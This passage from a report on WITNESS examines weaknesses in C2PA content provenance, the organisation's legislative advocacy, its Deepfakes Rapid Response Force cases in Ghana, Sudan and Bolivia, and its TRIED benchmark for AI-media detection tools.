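Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the C2PA specifications and several validators in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They point out that C2PA's only security promises are that validators can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers concluded that versions 2.2 to 2.4 fulfill neither promise.

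Researchers replaced the timestamp on an image, and validators showed the new date without a warning. They were also able to change the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone leaves location data outside the protected part of the file. The validator from ProofMode, the project WITNESS helped start, displayed the false location.

In another case, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Credentials can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

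Two of these weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. C2PA made revocation checks optional because an online check can reveal which certificate someone is examining. The Pixel leaves location unprotected so that people can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the standard could provide both privacy and security. Validators could download a full list of revoked certificates, which reveals less about what a person is viewing, and extra signatures could allow redaction without leaving the location open to forgery.

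A C2PA drafter told the World Privacy Forum that most earlier forgery tests showed faults in products, possibly built on old versions, rather than in the specifications. That does not answer the newer findings, because the optional revocation checks and loosely attached timestamps are part of the specifications. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions in early 2026, but version 2.4 incorporated none. For now, the researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence, the uses that matter most to WITNESS.

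Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, has also acknowledged limits. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) studied what validators could conclude if AI-generated media carried a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Of 60 combinations of results, only 20 gave high confidence. All 20 required either a valid manifest in the file or a watermark that led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. A compressed copy of the bystander's video would not qualify, because its hash would no longer match.

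The study also describes "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. Someone could use an AI tool to change a trivial detail in an authentic photograph, then point to the resulting AI label as proof that the whole picture is fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers the original and marking the changed area.

They also found that ordinary offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware, because an owner or attacker may be able to interfere with the signing software. The problem is more manageable on phones, which can isolate that software and report whether anyone has tampered with it.

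Young and colleagues recommend considering public tools that show only high-confidence results. This would prevent some misleading labels but would also withhold weaker evidence that could support a bystander's account. They cite WITNESS on this problem and propose giving forensic investigators access to the weaker signals. They also want industry to help stop people from discrediting authentic footage that has no credentials.

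### California and New York

WITNESS has raised the problem of lost credentials with lawmakers. This work fits the purpose of Ford's 2025 grant and part of the purpose of the Filecoin Foundation's award. On August 17, 2026, WITNESS (2026) wrote to California state senator Josh Becker in support of SB 1000, an AI transparency bill that would require generative AI providers to attach disclosures that are permanent or very hard to remove.

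WITNESS pointed out that a Content Credential cannot remain unchanged after even a crop, because it is tied to the file's exact data. It proposed two amendments. The first would require a provider's AI system, where technically feasible, to create a new disclosure linked to the original when it makes a minor change to a file. The second would apply the same duty to companies that license the system.

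The letter also defended a rule requiring providers to end the license of anyone who removes the disclosure feature. GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs had objected that this rule conflicts with open-source licensing. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, replied that none of the AI systems the bill would cover are currently open source and that open-source licenses can accommodate the rule. WITNESS sided with the Conservancy and argued that without the rule, a licensee could remove the disclosures and face no consequences.

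These proposals put duties on AI companies rather than on people who film, which fits WITNESS's view that provenance should be a choice for witnesses. They would not fully solve the bystander's problem, since a social media platform could still strip the manifest. Starting in 2027, a separate California law, AB 853, will bar large platforms from knowingly removing such records.

In New York, WITNESS has also worked on rules for provenance, AI disclosures and personal data. On November 11, 2026, WITNESS described its work in both states as an effort to strengthen legislation. That description leaves unclear whether either state has adopted its proposals.

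### Working inside an industry coalition

A human rights group can make an industry coalition look more trustworthy than it is. C2PA can point to its harms model and privacy guidance, but companies do not have to follow the guidance. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory warn that companies can use such documents to suggest they have dealt with human rights concerns when they have changed nothing.

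The case for joining is that early decisions are the easiest to influence. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory say that once the guiding principles mentioned privacy and misuse, WITNESS could hold other members to those commitments without reopening the argument each time. Staying out would have kept WITNESS's name off the project, but large technology companies would probably have built a provenance standard anyway.

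On balance, WITNESS's decision to join C2PA looks justified. The standard does not require people to disclose their identity, and it allows redaction. Both features help the people WITNESS represents, though how much credit WITNESS deserves for them is uncertain. Membership has not stopped WITNESS from speaking out, as the surveillance report shows.

WITNESS has much less influence over how companies use the standard. C2PA now certifies products through a conformance program, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program relies largely on companies' own reports. WITNESS has asked for an independent body that could investigate harmful products and recommend revoking their certificates, even when the products meet the technical rules. This body was still a concept in 2025, and in July 2026 WITNESS said that the governance mechanisms it considered necessary did not yet fully exist. If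 C2PA never accepts such outside oversight, the objection to WITNESS's membership will become much stronger.

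## Checking suspected fakes, 2023 to 2026

Most clips in circulation carry no Content Credentials, so journalists have to examine the files themselves. Many newsrooms lack the tools and training to do so.

WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to check suspected fakes in March 2023, when generative AI was making fakes cheap and easy to produce and demand for detection was growing. According to WITNESS's *Deepfake Rapid Response Force*, the organization had found three obstacles since 2018: journalists and activists could not reach forensic specialists, the available tools were unreliable, and their results were hard to interpret. The disputed Myanmar confession of 2021 had involved all three.

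WITNESS began a new round of consultations the same month, bringing more than 20 journalists, activists, technologists and others from six African countries to Nairobi for two days. Given the timing, this meeting did not prompt the Force, but WITNESS later cited it as evidence of a "detection equity gap", meaning that detection tools work worst for the people who need them most. In Bogotá later that year, participants warned that efforts to remove bias from AI models could do more harm than good unless underrepresented communities led them. WITNESS (2023) reported that they wanted Latin Americans to make AI technologies their own.

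More than 40 people attended the Bangkok workshop on July 31 and August 1, 2024. Like the earlier groups, they ranked threats and possible responses (Boonpattanaporn, 2024, *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media and Generative AI*). By then the Force had been working on real cases for more than a year.

### How the Force works

The Force mostly serves fact-checkers and local journalists who have little access to detection tools, though human rights groups also submit material. Its manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN in 2024 that the Force was less likely to help *The New York Times* or *The Guardian*, which have their own investigators.

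Newsrooms apply through an online form. WITNESS looks for "high-impact" clips, especially where a fake could contribute to violence or damage democracy or human rights. It takes on some of the most difficult cases, according to its *Expression of interest* form for people who want to join the Force.

WITNESS then sends the file to outside specialists. In 2024 it had 15 teams with about 40 experts from research and business, covering audio, video, images and local context. Several teams may examine the same file. They run their own detection models and, when those are not enough, study the metadata, the content and the accounts that shared the file. The experts are unpaid, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*, WITNESS's study of detection tools.

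WITNESS staff rewrite the findings in plain language and explain anything that may have weakened them, such as poor sound. The experts may be unable to tell whether an item is fake. Journalists decide for themselves what to publish. WITNESS promises "timely" analysis but gives no turnaround time on its page about the service, so it is hard to judge how often an answer arrives before an election or before a rumor has done damage.

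In its pilot year, the Force analyzed dozens of clips and investigated six in depth, four of which were audio. Audio has remained its largest category. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that 64 percent of the cases were audio, 31 percent video and 5 percent images. Partners in Africa sent 30 percent of the cases, those in Asia and Europe 28 percent each, and those in Latin America 14 percent. Fake audio is cheap to make, and reverse searches don't help with an invented phone call, so fact-checkers depend more heavily on detection.

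### Cases from Ghana, Sudan and Bolivia

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice president, was filmed telling small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged the country's forests and rivers, and the video caused an uproar. His campaign dismissed it as doctored.

According to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), a WITNESS program manager and a Ghanaian news editor, the broadcaster GHOne then asked two sign language interpreters to translate the signing visible on stage, but their translations differed. Journalists next compared several versions of the speech, filmed from different angles, and heard the same words in each. The campaign's claim persisted, so the journalists turned to the Force.

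Four expert teams examined the footage and found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two of them also ran detection tools, which found no sign of it. All four noted that AI could not yet produce a full-body fake from several angles with the lips, sound and hand movements in sync. The candidate's camp did not respond to the findings.

This last argument was sound in 2024 but soon weakened. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) described new video models that could generate long scenes with synchronized speech and motion. Independent recordings of the same speech are more durable evidence, provided investigators can establish where each one came from.

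The case was a clear example of the liar's dividend. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that in a third of the cases escalated to the Force in 2024, politicians falsely claimed that genuine content was AI-generated.

The Force could not determine whether a leaked walkie-talkie recording from Sudan was authentic. The recording appeared to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians, according to *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025). Radio conversations often occupy different frequencies from the audio that developers use to train detectors, and the models could not give a conclusive result. The analysts reported that their confidence was low.

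Human expertise was decisive in a Bolivian case from 2025. A leaked recording supposedly captured former president Evo Morales planning to disrupt the elections. The Force received only a degraded copy, made by playing the audio on another device and recording it. A native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the speech rhythms and grammar and helped confirm that the recording was authentic.

Experts can also correct a tool's mistakes. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters, but experts found that the detector had reacted to blurred areas and a red circle added to point out a detail. Experts who do not know the language or local context, however, often have to rely on the tool's result alone. Wojciak and anlen report that this happened several times in 2025.

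### The TRIED benchmark

In July 2025, WITNESS launched TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a benchmark based on these experiences. TRIED is a checklist of questions about how a tool works for the people who use it, whereas a benchmark is usually a set of test files that produces a score. To write it, anlen and Wojciak (2025) reviewed the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed its experts and the fact-checkers it had helped.

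| Criterion | What developers should do | A problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world performance | Test the tool before release on compressed, low-resolution and noisy files, and adapt it to new kinds of fakes | A suspected AI video of the Philippine president was too poor in quality to analyze |
| Transparency | Show the evidence for a result, disclose the tool's limits and avoid bare labels such as "real" or "fake" | Fact-checkers had trouble interpreting confidence scores |
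| Accessibility | Make the tool affordable and easy to use, preferably offline, and explain what happens to uploaded files | One voice tool required users to know the Python programming language |
| Fairness | Train and test the tool on many languages, regions and skin tones, and collect the data lawfully | Darker skin and heavy compression together hindered analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video |
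| Durability | Update the tool regularly, tell users about changes and withdraw it when maintenance ends | Some teams had to update their models after receiving noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria |
| Integration | Design the tool to work alongside other methods of verification | Tools disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier, which experts authenticated by other means |

TRIED recommends disclosing the kinds of media a detector can handle, but not its source code or the specific patterns it looks for. Full transparency would help forgers, as open access to detectors does.

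Accuracy scores can mislead because they depend on the test files. A detector may do very well on clear footage of one person facing the camera and fail on a clip that has passed through several messaging apps. The study cites Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, on which both commercial and open-source detectors performed poorly. The open-source ones improved significantly after researchers trained them on similar material. A single score also does not show which languages or groups of people a tool handles badly.

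WITNESS's best-known finding is that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36 percent of the cases analyzed. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* refers to more than 40 cases, so the figure represents about 15 failures. It probably overstates how often the tools would fail on an ordinary mix of clips, because journalists send the Force files that they cannot resolve themselves, and WITNESS favors difficult cases with high stakes. However, a journalist with a free online detector would probably have done worse than the Force's experts on the same files. In Mexico, public detectors gave conflicting results on two versions of a picture that supposedly showed President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo, and one labeled the original as manipulated.

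Larger tests in 2026 also found serious weaknesses in detectors. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-generated or edited images from news events and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The similarity to WITNESS's figure is a coincidence, since the two studies measured different things.

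*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a harder test. Of 16,038 AI-generated videos, 633 fooled all five people who reviewed them. Three types of detector could not reliably distinguish these from matching real footage. The researchers deliberately chose the most deceptive videos, but journalists would most need a detector for videos like these.

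### Brazil, Nepal and documentary film

On September 24, 2026, WITNESS launched its first regional force, in Brazil, ahead of the October election. It brought Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts into the existing model, which should reduce the problem of analysts not knowing the language or politics. It was also a step toward the regional ownership that participants in Bogotá had requested.

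The Brazilian fact-checking organization Aos Fatos had already found at least 50 TikTok videos of fake street interviews in which nonexistent voters discussed the candidates Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. The videos had millions of views. WITNESS's news updates through November 19 included no results for the Brazilian force, so the force's effect on the election is unknown.

Two days before the Brazilian launch, WITNESS published five lessons from the floods in Nepal. On August 26, a glacial collapse on the border with Tibet had sent ice, rock and water down two valleys, killing more than 1,380 people in Nepal and leaving over 5,100 missing. The lessons cover the limits of AI detection, the growing power of technology companies to determine what is real, and the need for human investigation in a crisis.

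Fact-checkers' reports on the floods illustrate these points. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organization, asked an Indian team of deepfake analysts about a clip that blamed the flooding on a dam collapse. The team ran five detection tools, examined the video by hand, and concluded that it was AI-generated. Alt News needed only a reverse image search to find that another video, with more than 5.8 million views, was real footage of a 2025 flood in India. An AI detector could not have caught this shallowfake because the footage was real.

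Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, examined two pictures said to show a Nepali town before and after the flood. OpenAI's verification tool found invisible watermarks in both, which meant that they were made with the company's software. Such a match is strong evidence, but a picture without a watermark may still be fake. Fact-checkers also depend on the company to keep the tool available and accurate.

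Some people even denied that the disaster had happened. Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax* answered them with eyewitness videos, satellite images and seismic data, so its case did not depend on any single video.

On November 19, WITNESS launched Reality Check, an initiative on AI in documentary film and visual journalism, with the Co-Creation Studio at MIT, the Archival Producers Alliance and the International Documentary Association. The Co-Creation Studio had previously worked on Deepfakery. The partners plan to share research and coordinate their responses to AI. WITNESS is concerned about both fakes and the liar's dividend in this work.

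### Can a small service keep pace?

The Force can examine only a tiny fraction of the synthetic media in circulation. The 40 or so cases that TRIED draws on amount to fewer than two a month, although the Force may have examined other clips that WITNESS did not count. Aos Fatos found about as many fake interviews on one platform in one country. The Force relies on volunteers, and WITNESS has said that expansion depends on resources and its partners' capacity.

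Wojciak and anlen acknowledge that detection "continues to lag" behind generation. WITNESS responds by reserving the experts for the hardest cases and helping other people handle the rest. It trains local journalists to trace sources and find corroborating footage, asks developers to build tools that work on degraded files, and supports provenance standards to complement detection. It also planned to extend the Force's election support to Gabon in 2025 and Uganda in 2026.

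This division of labor is sensible, but ordinary verification is also getting harder. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, WITNESS staff warn that AI can now imitate the scenes and locations that investigators use to check a video. The Force can still be valuable if it settles a few important disputes in time. To show that it does, WITNESS would need to publish response times and a fuller record of outcomes.

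### A change of leadership

Sam Gregory stepped down as executive director of WITNESS on August 28, 2026, two days after the Nepal disaster. According to WITNESS, he had spent 25 years at the organization, the last three and a half in that role. WITNESS published the Nepal lessons and launched the Brazilian force before it announced a successor.

On October 22, WITNESS named Polly Fields to serve as interim executive director while its board looks for a permanent one. Fields had served on the board for seven years, including three as co-chair, and had earlier founded the Dropbox Foundation, which gives human rights organizations unrestricted support.
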